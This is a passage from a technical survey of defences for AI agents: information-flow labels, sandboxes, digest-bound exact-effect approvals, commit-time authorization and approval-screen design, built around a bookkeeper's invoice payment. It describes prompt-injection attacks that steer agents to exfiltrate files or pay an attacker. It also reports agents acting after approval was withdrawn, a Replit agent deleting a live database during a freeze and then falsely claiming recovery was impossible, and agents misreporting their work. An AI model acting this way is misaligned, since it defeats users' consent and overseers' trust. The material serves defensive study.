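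FIDES reduces this loss by hiding untrusted results in variables. The model sees the variable's name and can pass it to a tool, much like a SecureClaw handle. If the model needs information about the contents, a second model with no tools reads them and answers, an arrangement Simon Willison proposed in 2023. The harness can restrict the answer to yes or no, for example on whether an email asks for a meeting, which leaves an attacker very little room to pass on an instruction.

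With its checks on, FIDES stopped every AgentDojo attack, while the basic agent without checks let 152 succeed (by the researchers' own recount, which removed cases the benchmark had misjudged). It completed 52.5% of the banking tasks, still far below 98.8%, though partly by design. Several banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which a system built to prevent files from controlling the agent should refuse to do. A stronger model also used the variables better, with completion of the travel tasks rising from 41% to 68% when OpenAI's o1 replaced GPT-4o.

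The bookkeeper's payment suits this design because neither the amount nor the account has to come from the invoice, so the agent can make the transfer while the whole invoice stays in a variable. If either had to come from the invoice, the harness would need an exception for that one number, as in APEX's rent example.

Costa and colleagues acknowledge that labels follow data only when it passes directly from one place to another, so an observer who can see which tools the agent calls may still learn something about the data. An attacker can also send an email telling the second model to write an empty summary. FIDES would allow the agent to send that summary, because the attacker changed the message but not the plan. Someone also has to assign the labels correctly. The researchers inferred who may read an email from its addresses, although people may have shared it more widely.

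CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues also presented in 2025, goes further in separating the plan from the data. Its planner writes code, and a special interpreter runs it, enforcing capabilities on the order of the steps and the data passed between them. When Ma and Schmid adapted CaMeL's released software to AgentDojo, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29.9% of tasks when it wasn't under attack, about half of SecureClaw's share. They were comparing a rival with their own system, and the adaptation may have reduced CaMeL's performance. Still, the result fits Costa and colleagues' finding that agents complete fewer tasks when they can't act freely on what they read.

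### A sandbox in place of prompts

Labels and handles work on calls that pass through a tool the harness can interpret, but a coding agent does much of its reading in a shell. *TraceLab* (2026) found that running a command was the most common tool call for both Claude and Codex, ahead of the tools for reading and editing files. A limit on the file-reading tool doesn't stop a command from printing the same file, and CapScope's file limits had this gap with search commands.

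A sandbox enforces the limit through the operating system, so it applies to every program the agent starts. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes one for Claude Code that lets commands run without a prompt within two boundaries. Commands can read and write in the project folder but cannot modify files elsewhere. They can reach the internet only through a proxy, a relay outside the sandbox that connects to approved sites and prompts the user about new ones.

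The 84% fall in prompts mentioned earlier comes from Anthropic's internal use. The company doesn't say how it counted the prompts, how many people took part or what work they were doing. Claude Code already let the agent read files without asking, so most of the reduction probably came from shell commands. The figure is a fair indication of how many interruptions a boundary can remove, but it doesn't measure how much damage agents did before or after.

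Anthropic says that a sandbox needs both a file boundary and a network boundary. An agent with open network access could send out sensitive files such as SSH keys, which let their holder log in to other machines. An agent that could change any file could break out of the sandbox and then reach the network. In its post's detailed description of the file boundary, Anthropic mentions blocking changes outside the project folder but not blocking reads there. If commands can read those files, only the network boundary prevents the keys from being sent to an attacker, unless the user also blocks specific paths, which the settings allow.

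For its cloud version, Anthropic used an arrangement similar to SecureClaw's handles. The credentials for Git, the system that stores versions of the code, stay outside the sandbox. The agent sends its request to a proxy, which checks, for instance, that the request will change only the permitted branch, then adds the real credentials. Because the agent never has these credentials, injected text can't make it reveal them.

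An agent can still leak data through approved network destinations. If the list includes a site where anyone can open an account, an injected instruction could make the agent upload files to an attacker's account there, and the proxy would allow it because the site is approved. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026), failures along permitted outgoing paths were among those that led Anthropic to revise its designs.

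The bookkeeper's contract has the same weakness on a smaller scale, because the agent is allowed to read the supplier's mail and write to the supplier. If the thief has broken into the supplier's mailbox, anything the agent quotes in its note goes to the thief. Each call is within the contract, but harm can build up over several calls. A cap on fields limits how much the note could contain, and a person who reads the note before it goes out might notice something odd.

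### Counting the bookkeeper's prompts

Suppose the agent needs 14 calls to pay the invoice. Eleven are reads: two mail searches, eight messages and the invoice. The agent then drafts the payment note in its own workspace, makes the transfer and sends the email.

| Design | Prompts | What the user answers |
|---|---|---|
| Per-call approval | 14 | Every call |
| Contract with bounded reads | 3 | The contract, the transfer, the email |
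| Unlimited reads, no contract | 2 | The transfer, the email |

In this invented task, the contract removes 11 of the 14 prompts, or 79%. That figure is not evidence of safety, and it holds only if the agent never needs an amendment. It also counts all prompts equally, although confirming a contract with several limits takes longer than allowing one mail search.

The last row shows how the prompt count can mislead. The agent with the contract needs one more prompt, to set the limits, than an agent that may read the entire mailbox without asking. Without those limits, an injected instruction could reach far more of the bookkeeper's private mail.

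## Exact-effect approvals: tying a yes to one action

With a contract and bounded reads in place, the bookkeeper still has to approve the transfer and the email. The contract's EUR 2,000 limit could let a wrong amount through, but an exact-effect approval covers only the exact payment the bookkeeper agreed to. European banks have worked under a similar rule for years.

### A code that fits one payment

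*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) governs how banks check that a payment comes from the customer. Its basic method, strong customer authentication, requires at least two of three kinds of proof: something the customer knows, such as a password; something the customer has, such as a phone; and a physical trait, such as a fingerprint. The check produces an authentication code that the bank may accept only once.

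Article 5 adds a requirement called dynamic linking. The bank must show the payer the amount and the payee, and the code must be specific to both. Changing either one invalidates the code. The bank must also protect the amount, the payee and the information on the payer's screen from tampering throughout the process. The European Banking Authority notes that the regulation doesn't prescribe a technical method, so the code doesn't have to be computed on the payer's device.

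Dynamic linking doesn't tie a code to an invoice number, so two valid codes could pay the same invoice twice. For a batch of payments, the regulation requires the code to be specific to the total and the payees, but not to the amount each payee receives.

Banks may also skip the code in some cases, including many remote payments of up to EUR 30 and payments to beneficiaries the customer has listed as trusted. Changing that list requires strong authentication, but if the supplier is already on it, the bank may accept the transfer without a new code. The approval in the harness is then the only one the bookkeeper gives.

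Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, applies the same idea to purchases by agents, using statements called mandates that the user signs cryptographically. In the version Google announced, a user who is present signs a cart mandate for exact items at an exact price, which is an exact-effect approval. A user who will be away can instead sign an intent mandate in advance, with conditions such as a price limit, and the agent may buy something that meets them. This is closer to a task contract, since the user never sees the final purchase.

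### Writing the action down

A bank's payment form has fixed fields, but an agent may have dozens of tools with different inputs. The harness therefore converts each proposed call into an effect descriptor, a standard written form that contains the tool, the target and every argument. For the supplier's invoice, it might look like this, with invented values:

```
{
  "tool": "bank_transfer",
  "from_account": "business-account-01",
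  "to_account": "supplier-account-4417",
  "amount_cents": 184000,
  "currency": "EUR",
  "reference": "March invoice 0318",
  "preconditions": {
    "invoice_status": "unpaid",
    "amount_due_cents": 184000
  }
}
```

The standard form fixes the order of the fields and the format of each value, so the same action always produces the same text. The amount is in cents because "1.840" means one thousand eight hundred and forty in Germany but less than two in Britain.

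The harness must also replace names with the specific things they refer to, because "the supplier" could mean a different account by the time the payment runs.

Zhang (2026), in *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call*, calls this problem stale consent. Suppose a user approves an email to a mailing list with three members, and someone adds a fourth before the agent sends it. The same call would now send the email to someone the user didn't approve. A call's effect can also change when a service reruns a search, fills in a default value or follows a pointer that now leads to another file.

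Zhang collected 1,377 valid proposals from real language models in four controlled environments. Approvals tied to the tool, the session or the call's arguments led to unsafe, broader effects in 7.8% of the proposals. Filling in the real values before asking worked well where possible, but it was possible in only 49.0% of cases and still missed some changed pointers and default values. The environments were designed to study this problem, so 7.8% is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary work. The risk was much higher with interfaces that accept changeable references than with those that require concrete values.

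Zhang's own system, EffectGuard, first performs a dry run to find out what the call would affect. The user approves that result, and EffectGuard checks it again immediately before execution. If *E* is the effect the user approved and *E*′ the effect the call would have now, it proceeds only if

*E*′ ⊆ *E*.

In the mailing-list example, EffectGuard would stop the email if someone had joined the list but not if someone had left. In the test, it allowed no unsafe effects and blocked no harmless ones. Refusing whenever anything had changed was equally safe but blocked some harmless actions. For a payment, the harness should still require an exact match, since paying EUR 1,400 to a supplier who is owed EUR 1,840 would leave part of the debt unpaid.

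### Binding the approval to the descriptor

The harness next computes a digest, a short fingerprint of the descriptor. With a standard function such as SHA-256, changing one character produces a different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same digest. The harness then stores the user's approval with the digest.

UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a lecture on approvals for automated systems, gives a compact design. The approval record contains the digest, the identity of the approver, the time of approval, an expiry time 15 minutes later and a nonce, which is a random number that works only once. Let *h* be the approved digest, *n* the nonce and *U* the set of nonces already used. At time *t*, the software may execute descriptor *d* only if

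*H*(*d*) = *h*, *t* < *t*ₑₓₚ, *n* ∉ *U*, and every precondition in *d* still holds,

where *H* is the digest function and *t*ₑₓₚ the expiry time. The software marks the nonce as used and executes the stored descriptor. It doesn't ask the model to write the call again, because the model might write something different.

Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority* applies the same rule to an employee who asks for access to a dashboard. The service that grants access takes the details from the approved record, "not from anything the agent says." The article adds that an approval is worthless if the agent can press the button itself. For riskier requests, it recommends requiring something the agent can't produce, such as a fingerprint or a tap on a passkey (a login credential stored on the user's device).

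The person must also see the real action. Weng (2026) observes in *What You Approve Is What Executes* that coding agents themselves write the summaries that users approve, so a summary may not match the action. *Approval Laundering* (2026) describes Weng's solution as displaying every security-relevant fact that an analyzer can reliably extract from the action. If the analyzer can't classify an action, the display marks it as high-risk or impossible to inspect.

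Finally, the software writes a receipt. The Texas lecture recommends recording which approval released the action, the results of the final checks and the identifiers that the outside service returned. The agent's statement that it paid a supplier isn't evidence that it did, but someone can compare the receipt with outside records, such as the bank's record of the transfer.

### Three ways the transfer can go wrong

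Suppose the bookkeeper approves EUR 1,840 and the agent then submits EUR 1,990. The task contract would allow the new amount, but the digest no longer matches, so the harness refuses to proceed without a new approval.

This works only if the amount changes after the approval. If the agent misreads the invoice before the approval, the descriptor will already contain EUR 1,990, and the bookkeeper has to notice the mistake. The precondition on the amount due could also catch it, if the amount due comes from the bookkeeper's accounts and not from the agent's reading of the invoice.

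**The connection fails.** The bank makes the transfer, but its confirmation never arrives. If the harness sends a second request that isn't linked to the first, the supplier could be paid twice, receiving EUR 3,680. *Small agents should know what their tools do* covers this case in its definition of effect safety. Under that definition, an agent must never repeat a write that isn't safe to repeat, must have the user confirm every destructive action, and must read the relevant state before changing it.

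A single-use approval prevents the second payment, but if the harness just refuses the retry, the bookkeeper won't know whether the first one went through. Sending the nonce to the bank with the transfer is better, because the bank can then recognize a repeat and return the original result. In Biometric Update's example, an identical retry returns the original tracking number without creating a second request, while a request for a different dashboard needs fresh confirmation. If the bank doesn't recognize repeated requests, the harness must look up the first transfer before trying again.

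A colleague pays the invoice by hand two minutes after the bookkeeper approves the same transfer. The descriptor hasn't changed, the approval hasn't expired and the nonce is unused. Only the precondition fails, because the accounts now list the invoice as paid. A bank code linked to the amount and the payee would still be valid.

The harness might also check the accounts a second before the colleague's payment appears there and send the transfer a second after it appears. Preventing this requires the final check and the transfer to happen as one indivisible step, which is difficult when the accounts and the money are in different systems.

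### Authority at the moment of action

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) addresses this problem with commit-time authorization. The service that makes the change must check the agent's authority at the last point where the service can still refuse. To approve the change, the service needs a complete justification with up to five parts.

| Part | In the bookkeeper's case |
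|---|---|
| Grant | A live approval for this exact transfer |
| Premises | The invoice is still unpaid |
| Dependencies | A second signature, if the company requires one, is complete |
| Binding | The request matches the approved transfer |
| Eligibility | Nobody has cancelled or replaced the task |

Let *x* be the current state together with the exact action, and let *C* be the available justifications. The service may act only if

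there is some *J* ∈ *C* such that Valid(*x*, *J*).

The facts that permit an action must all belong to the same approval. Suppose the bookkeeper approves the payment when the invoice record is at version 7. A colleague corrects the record, creating version 8, approves the payment for that version, and then withdraws that approval. The bookkeeper's approval is still active, and the record is at version 8. Software that checked those two facts separately would make the payment, although no active approval covers version 8. Santos-Grueiro's system, CommitGate, rejects the payment because the two facts belong to different approvals. If two people had approved the same version and one withdrew, the other's approval would still be enough.

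When one service holds the approval and another makes the change, CommitGate uses a reservation. The approval service issues a single-use permission for the exact action, valid for a time *τ*, and the other service uses it up in the same step as the change. If both services' clocks are within *ε* of a common time, the action can occur at most

*τ* + 2*ε*

after the reservation was issued. The user can't stop the action by withdrawing approval during that interval, so the interval should be short. In tests with sixteen client processes changing separate records on one cloud machine, 95.5% of attempts finished within a 100-millisecond window and 99.95% within 300 milliseconds. A person's approval can therefore last 15 minutes while the reservation made from it lasts less than a second. Compared with a simpler authorization program, CommitGate added less than a millisecond on average to a process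 that took about 50.

Products have failed in the ways this design is meant to prevent. Santos-Grueiro found 17 published security advisories for flaws, since fixed, in Cursor, Claude Code and OpenClaw. In 12, the product did something the approval had never covered, such as running an approved command in a different folder. In the other five, the approval remained valid after something it depended on had changed, such as the contents of a script. Thirteen of the 17 advisories were for OpenClaw, and the collection doesn't show how often such failures occur.

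### Do agents notice that an approval has lapsed?

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether models would stop on their own. The instructions allowed a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. After the agent had begun preparing or making the change, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the approval or altered one of the conditions. The agent received no signal in some runs, a notice in others, and a tool for checking the status in others. The table shows in how many runs the agent completed the task through an unauthorized action when the service itself did not check.

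| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because its provider's safety filter refused the other runs. The first column is a little unfair to the models, because they could have discovered only 14 of the 36 changes with their ordinary reading tools. Even in those 14 cases, GPT-5.6 Sol completed an unauthorized action 8 times and Sonnet 9 times. The stronger models respected a notice almost every time, but only GPT-5.6 Sol regularly used the status tool. Even a model that always checks can miss a withdrawal that comes after its last check, so the service has to make the final decision.

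No unauthorized actions occurred with commit-time checks in the service, which is expected because the service and the test's scorer apply the same rule. In the 42 cases where an agent had a legitimate way to continue after a refusal, GPT-5.6 Sol found one 30 times, Fable 29, Gemma 27, Sonnet 16 and Qwen 9. In a separate coding test, the three strongest models tried to publish software after losing permission to do so. In 11 of 12 runs, they published it instead to a test site that their instructions named as the fallback and that they had separate permission to use.

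Ordinary benchmarks can miss the problem. In three customer-service tasks from the benchmark τ-bench, Santos-Grueiro withdrew permission just before the agent's first change. Four of the models still made the change in every run, and the official scorer gave them full credit because it checked only the final database.

Strict checks can also block harmless actions. In another test, the policy tied each approval to the version of a whole support ticket, so a change to a field the agent had never read voided the approval. All five models also grouped two approved changes in one message. The first change created a new version of the ticket, which invalidated the approval for the second. Under such a policy, the bookkeeper would have to approve the transfer again if a colleague added a comment to the invoice record. Such repeat requests add to approval fatigue without making the payment safer.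 The descriptor should therefore include only the conditions that matter to the decision. When Santos-Grueiro limited the checks to relevant facts, nine harmless changes went ahead that a service-wide version counter had blocked.

### Preview and commit in SecureClaw

SecureClaw uses handles to keep private values away from the model, and it also controls outgoing actions. Ma and Schmid assume that an attacker may have taken over all the software around the model, so they put the final check in a separate program, the executor. Only the executor can reach the outside service.

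In the preview stage, the agent proposes an action and its inputs. The trusted gateway adds the user's identity, the session and details such as the recipient and the document version, then writes the complete request *ρ* in standard form. It computes

*h* = HMAC(*k*, Canon(*ρ*)),

where Canon(*ρ*) is the standard form and *k* a secret key. HMAC is a digest that only someone with the key can compute, so the agent can't create a valid one for a different request. A policy engine then allows or denies the request with that digest.

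In the commit stage, the executor recomputes the digest and checks that the authorization matches it, is recent and hasn't been used. It also checks for the user's confirmation if the policy requires one. If these checks pass, it replaces the handles with the real values and carries out the action. If the agent changes the recipient after the preview, the digest no longer matches and the executor rejects the action.

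Approval in this protocol usually comes from rules that someone wrote earlier, and the user may confirm only high-risk actions. The protocol guarantees that the executed request is the authorized one, whether a person or a rule authorized it. Ma and Schmid tested the executor with 25 invalid requests and 4 valid ones, and it handled all 29 correctly. In a separate payment example, it blocked four unauthorized transfers and allowed the legitimate one. These tests are small and cover only cases the researchers thought of, but they test the executor directly, so the results don't depend on whether a model resists an attack.

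When SecureClaw refuses an action, it returns a fixed message with a safe next step, such as saving a draft and asking for approval, so the agent can continue the task. On 50 tasks from the ASB benchmark, these messages raised completion from 70% to 86%, and still no attack succeeded. On 30 tasks from AgentLeak, completion rose from 40.0% to 66.7%.

### Where the values came from

A digest protects the thief's account number as faithfully as the supplier's. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, therefore adds a check on the origin of each value. The system, called CXI, distinguishes writable context *W*, which an attacker could have altered, from protected fields *X*, such as the recipient of a payment. Its central rule is

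*W* ↛ *X* unless *W* → *D* → *X*,

where *D* is a typed release, a value that trusted code has checked and approved for one particular field. As in APEX's rent example, a release for the amount field would not let the invoice supply the account number.

CXI tracks influence as well as copied text. If the invoice causes the model to switch to another supplier on the trusted list of saved payees, CXI treats that choice as coming from the invoice, even though the account number came from the list. The same rule applies to the decision whether to act, so text in the invoice can't authorize a second payment or a retry.

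Before an action runs, CXI writes it in standard form and checks for authority over each protected field, for the effect and for performing the action now. It ties all three authorities to one record, the action manifest. A ledger then uses up the permission to act and issues a lease, which the outside tool requires. If the action changes after these checks, the manifest's digest changes too, and execution stops.

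The effects of some inputs, such as a code change, can be hard to see from their text alone, so CXI ties authorization to more than the text.

| Input | What the authorization covers |
|---|---|
| Code change | The starting version, the permitted paths, and the old and new contents |
| File | Its exact contents, location and access settings, and the state of the target |
| Database command | The parsed command and its values, the database structure, the user's role and the permitted changes |
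| Shell command | The exact arguments, settings and working folder, plus limits on files, network access and other programs |

Santos-Grueiro tested CXI in 400 coding episodes and recorded no unauthorized field, effect or action. A gate that refuses everything it can't verify should produce that result, so the number of completed tasks is a better measure of whether the design is usable. The agents safely completed 231 tasks. In the other 169 episodes, the software couldn't read the model's output in 73, the effect wasn't authorized in 61, and the authorized action ran but didn't complete the task in 35. In 720 AgentDojo episodes, the agents safely completed 199 tasks. That figure combines six test conditions, so it doesn't show how much the gate itself reduced completion.

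A smaller comparison shows why CXI checks several things at once. The full system rejected all 20 constructed attacks. A version that tracked the origin of arguments but not the authority to make the call rejected 12, and one with permissions for each field but no ledger rejected 10. In a test of retries, with 29 attempts to use a permission across 10 fault scenarios, the ledger identified two repeated requests as retries and allowed no duplicate actions. Santos-Grueiro states that preventing duplicates depends on the receiving service recognizing repeats too.

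Someone must still classify every field correctly. An audit of 24 tools with 149 fields found 18 problems in CXI's own policies, nine of them serious. Some inputs that could change the outside world were not labelled as such, and some approvals existed only as ordinary text. Santos-Grueiro corrected these problems, but a company with hundreds of tools would have to do the same work and might not find every mistake.

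### The database deleted during a code freeze

In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for software businesses. According to the Texas lecture, this happened on day nine of an 11-day project, after the user had repeatedly ordered a code freeze. The agent still ran a command that changed the structure of the live database and erased records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. It then falsely claimed that the data could not be restored.

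The lecture matches each failure with a missing control.

| What happened | Missing control |
|---|---|
| The freeze existed only as words, which the model could ignore | A rule in code that rejects the request |
| The same credential worked for the development and live databases | Separate credentials for actions with different consequences |
| No person saw the exact database change before it ran | Approval tied to the digest of a prepared change |
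| The agent's account was the only record | A receipt checked against the real database |

These controls would have helped to different degrees. If the agent's credential had worked only for the development database, the command could not have erased the live one, and no one would have needed to read an approval prompt. Exact approval would have helped only if the reviewer had understood what the command would delete. A receipt could not have prevented the loss, but checking the database and its backups would have exposed the false claim that recovery was impossible.

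The lecture recommends exact human approval for consequential actions outside the system, such as sending email or publishing grades, and approval by two people or a special emergency procedure for irreversible ones. It also warns that a program running overnight has no permission prompt unless its developers build one. If the approver is unavailable, the program should never treat silence as permission, but should stop and save the reason, the current state and a proposed next action for later review.

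### What an exact approval can miss

An approval can identify a call exactly and still omit some of its effects. *Agent Approval Laundering* (2026) describes a call to a documentation tool that also used network access, which the record of the call did not show. It proposes predicting such indirect effects and adding them to the record before the user decides. This works only for effects the software is built to look for.

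Nobody can list in advance the effects of some commands, such as a test program that runs the project's own code or an installer whose downloads change from day to day. A dry run can help, but the real run may behave differently, and some actions have no safe trial version. CXI ties approval of a shell command to limits on what the command can reach. The user then consents to a range of possible effects, so the protection comes from the sandbox as much as from the approval.

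Harm can also build up across approvals. Two payments of EUR 1,200 may each be correct and approved, yet together exceed a monthly limit of EUR 2,000. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes a ledger that tracks earlier actions and shows the user the combined effect of those actions and the next one. In its tests, a monitor based on this ledger sharply reduced the number of unsafe actions that ran.

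A digest cannot correct a bad decision. Suppose the bookkeeper believes the false bank details and amends the contract. The screen then correctly shows EUR 1,840 and the thief's account number, and the bookkeeper approves. The descriptor matches, the invoice is unpaid and the nonce is new, so the harness sends the money. If the bank also asks for a code, that code will be tied to the amount and the thief's account, and it will be valid.

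## What the approval screen shows, and how much it helps

A digest ties the bookkeeper's approval to one exact transfer, but people don't read digests, and few would want to read a descriptor with account codes and amounts in cents. Some program has to display the descriptor in readable form on a screen. How much the approval helps depends on who writes the text on that screen and whether the text covers anything beyond the next call.

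### Who writes the text

Weng's observation that coding agents write the summaries their users approve applies to payments too. In the running example, an agent that has accepted the false bank details might describe the transfer as "Pay the supplier's March invoice, EUR 1,840, to their updated account." This summary repeats the thief's claim to the only person who could still stop the payment, even though the agent isn't hiding anything.

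Ordinary code working from the descriptor could display this instead:

> Transfer EUR 1,840.00 to the account ending 9902. This account is not one of your saved payees. The account number comes from the March invoice.

The code takes the first sentence from the descriptor, the second from the list of payees and the third from a record of where each value came from. The thief controls the account number on the screen but not the words around it.

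*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tested 15 language models, but no people, as approvers. The models caught 98% of bad requests when trusted code wrote the approval text, compared with 30% when they saw only the agent's description. They also refused 16% of harmless near misses, though most of those refusals cited placeholder text in the test items.

An agent's description of its actions can also be unreliable when nobody has attacked the agent. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final reports with logs of their actions. Across 5,115 sessions, the reports mentioned about one action in eleven. Much of that gap is ordinary summarizing, since the median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. It is more worrying that reports stayed close to the logs when agents followed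 their stated plans, but increasingly resembled the plans as agents departed from them. One agent reported that all tests passed, although the log showed that it had never run a test program.

Those reports were written after the work, whereas an approval prompt describes only one call, so it has less to leave out. The same drift would still be dangerous in a prompt. If an agent describes a transfer by its plan ("pay the supplier") instead of its arguments, it leaves out the changed account number.

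Users complain about misreporting as well. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find 6,623 accounts of failures in Reddit posts about agents. In 679 of them, the agent had misreported its own actions. One user found that the agent had left one of 15 files unchanged, though it had reported changing it. People tend to post about unusual or infuriating failures, so these numbers don't show how often agents misreport. In a follow-up survey of 73 experienced users, the failures they rated most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice.

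### Harm built from permitted steps

An approval screen can describe the next call accurately without revealing the harm it would do. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices against the accounts and wants the outside auditor to receive only the totals. Injected instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor.

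The user wanted to hold back this file, but they have allowed the mail tool and approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. The descriptor is correct, and a digest would only guarantee that the auditor receives that exact file.

The researchers call this a cumulative violation, because a reviewer can recognize it only by relating the call to earlier steps. A local violation, such as a payment to a forbidden account, is visible in the call itself. In the bookkeeper's task, the transfer to the thief would be a local violation. A payment note with another client's records pasted in would be a cumulative violation if the screen showed only the supplier's address and the name of an attachment.

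*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer chain of actions. An agent answering a product inquiry has standing permission to search files and send email. It searches the user's home directory, finds a sensitive file, compresses it and tries to email the archive. The archive has a new name and different bytes, so a filter looking for the original text would probably miss it.

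*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this happens, using a calendar task that capped how much the agent could disclose in total. With the open model Qwen3-30B, the agent exceeded the cap in 22 of 60 runs, although every step passed its own check. When a guard compared each step with the task's purpose, the agent still exceeded the cap in 20 of 60 runs. A guard that added up the disclosures reduced this to zero and blocked none of the 120 legitimate control runs. A second model, Gemma 4, never exceeded the cap even without a guard, so the risk depends heavily on the model.

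### Tracking what a file was made from

To catch the auditor's file, the harness needs a record of what went into it. The monitor in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* records the calls the agent makes, with their real arguments and effects, and never uses the agent's own account. It builds a graph whose links mean "derived from," "copied to" or "granted access to." Let *L*(*z*) be the set of sources from which file *z* descends. If the agent writes a new file *z*′ from inputs *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, the monitor ensures that

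*L*(*z*′) ⊇ *L*(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*z*ₖ).

The agent may have read one of those inputs without using any of it. The monitor keeps the input in the file's ancestry anyway, because wrongly dropping it could hide a leak.

In the auditor case, the user allowed the agent to send sums of the raw rows but not copies of them. Both descend from those rows, so the monitor has to examine how the agent made the file as well as its ancestry.

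Before each consequential action *a*, the monitor predicts the combined effect of *a* and the steps behind it. It then gives one of three verdicts:

- Unknown, if the record of what led to *a* is incomplete.
- Violation, if the record is complete and the combined effect breaks the user's restriction.
- Allowed, in all other cases.

A monitor that can only report "safe" or "violation" would have to treat missing evidence as one or the other. Treating it as safe lets leaks through, while treating it as a violation produces false alarms, from which people learn to ignore the real ones.

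Keeping every ancestor also leads to label creep. As with the trust labels in FIDES, sensitivity spreads through later work, and the harness may block harmless steps. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated teams of agents sharing tasks of 20 tool calls. They measured the share of calls that introduced sensitive data or ran after the agent had been exposed to it.

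Direct links between agents reduced that share because messages passed through fewer intermediaries. In teams of five with four sensitive calls, the share of calls that became sensitive was about five percentage points higher when everything went through a central agent than in an ideal layout. Using more agents also helped, as did giving all the sensitive tools to a few of them. But labels spread even in the ideal layout, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that a system also needs a safe way to remove them.

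One way to remove unnecessary labels is to estimate which inputs influenced an output and drop the labels from the rest. *Sightline* (2026) removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels this way on one agent, with misses in 3.9% of episodes. A miss could be serious on an approval screen, because the reviewer might see a clean history for a file that contains private data.

### Four principles for the screen

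The monitor supplies the facts for an approval screen called the Cumulative Consent Ledger. The screen's design follows four principles, which the researchers apply to the auditor case.

The screen quotes the user's original restriction word for word, so a reviewer at step 12 doesn't have to remember exactly what they asked for at step 1. It also ties the review to the exact action. The screen takes the tool, file and recipient from the monitor's records, and the software checks again if the arguments change after the review.

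Directly above the buttons, the screen states the consequence of approval: the agent would send the approved auditor an attachment that came from raw invoice rows. A complete log would also show where the attachment came from and where it would go, but several lines apart, so the reviewer would have to connect the two.

The last principle is that every claim must be checkable. The screen highlights the two recorded events behind the statement and lets the reviewer open them. If evidence is missing, the screen shows a gap. The researchers consider this essential because a confident summary can lead people to stop checking.

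The screen doesn't label the action a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the consequence with the restriction. For the bookkeeper's payment note, an equivalent statement might be "This email contains text from another client's records and will go to the supplier."

Li and colleagues put more of this information into the choices the user is given. When an agent wants to email an attachment, the user can choose in the dialog which files it may attach and who may receive them. Their software also keeps a sensitivity label on files when they are compressed, so a rule set at the start of the session can block the archive in their example without asking anyone. In a study with 16 people, 15 preferred this system to prompts that cover a whole tool, and one had no preference, but this doesn't show that people would refuse a harmful request.

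### Four screens and 80 volunteers

The user study behind the Cumulative Consent Ledger did test whether people would refuse requests. The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and split them into four groups of 20, each with a different approval screen. After two practice trials, each volunteer approved or denied 12 requests, six harmful and six legitimate, for 960 decisions in all. The requests came from workflows of up to 12 steps involving email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing.

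| Screen | What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact call | The description and the tool's exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Chronological log | The exact call, the user's restriction and all earlier events in order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
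| Consent ledger | The same facts as the log, with linked events and a stated consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Deployed products mostly resemble the first two rows, since the approval prompts in Wang and colleagues' survey usually cover a single command or call.

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. They approved 66 of 120 harmful requests with the plain prompt and 39 with the log. Showing the exact arguments accounted for about half of that drop. Even then, reviewers approved 43.3% of the harmful requests, so an exact-effect approval that displays only the call still lets many of them through.

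The ledger contained the same facts as the log, so comparing the two isolates the effect of better arrangement. Harmful approvals fell from 39 with the log to 29 with the ledger, a difference of 8.3 percentage points. After adjusting for task type, workflow length, request order and differences among people and scenarios, the estimated change was -7.9 points, with a 95% interval from -19.7 to 3.8, so the data are compatible with a large benefit, no effect or a small increase in harmful approvals. With only 20 people per screen, a few unusually careful reviewers could account for much of the gap.

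The evidence that arrangement saves time is somewhat better. Reviewers decided about 5.4 seconds faster with the ledger than with the log, with an interval from 0.1 to 11.0 seconds. They answered 81.7% of comprehension questions correctly with the ledger, 76.7% with the log and 57.1% with the plain prompt, but the interval for the difference between the ledger and the log again includes zero. Both detailed screens took more effort to use, scoring 43.0 (ledger) and 44.3 (log) on a standard workload scale, compared with 27.3 for the plain prompt.

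The ledger group's confidence matched its accuracy slightly better than the log group's did. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), by contrast, a clearer display made people faster and more confident without meaningfully improving their accuracy.

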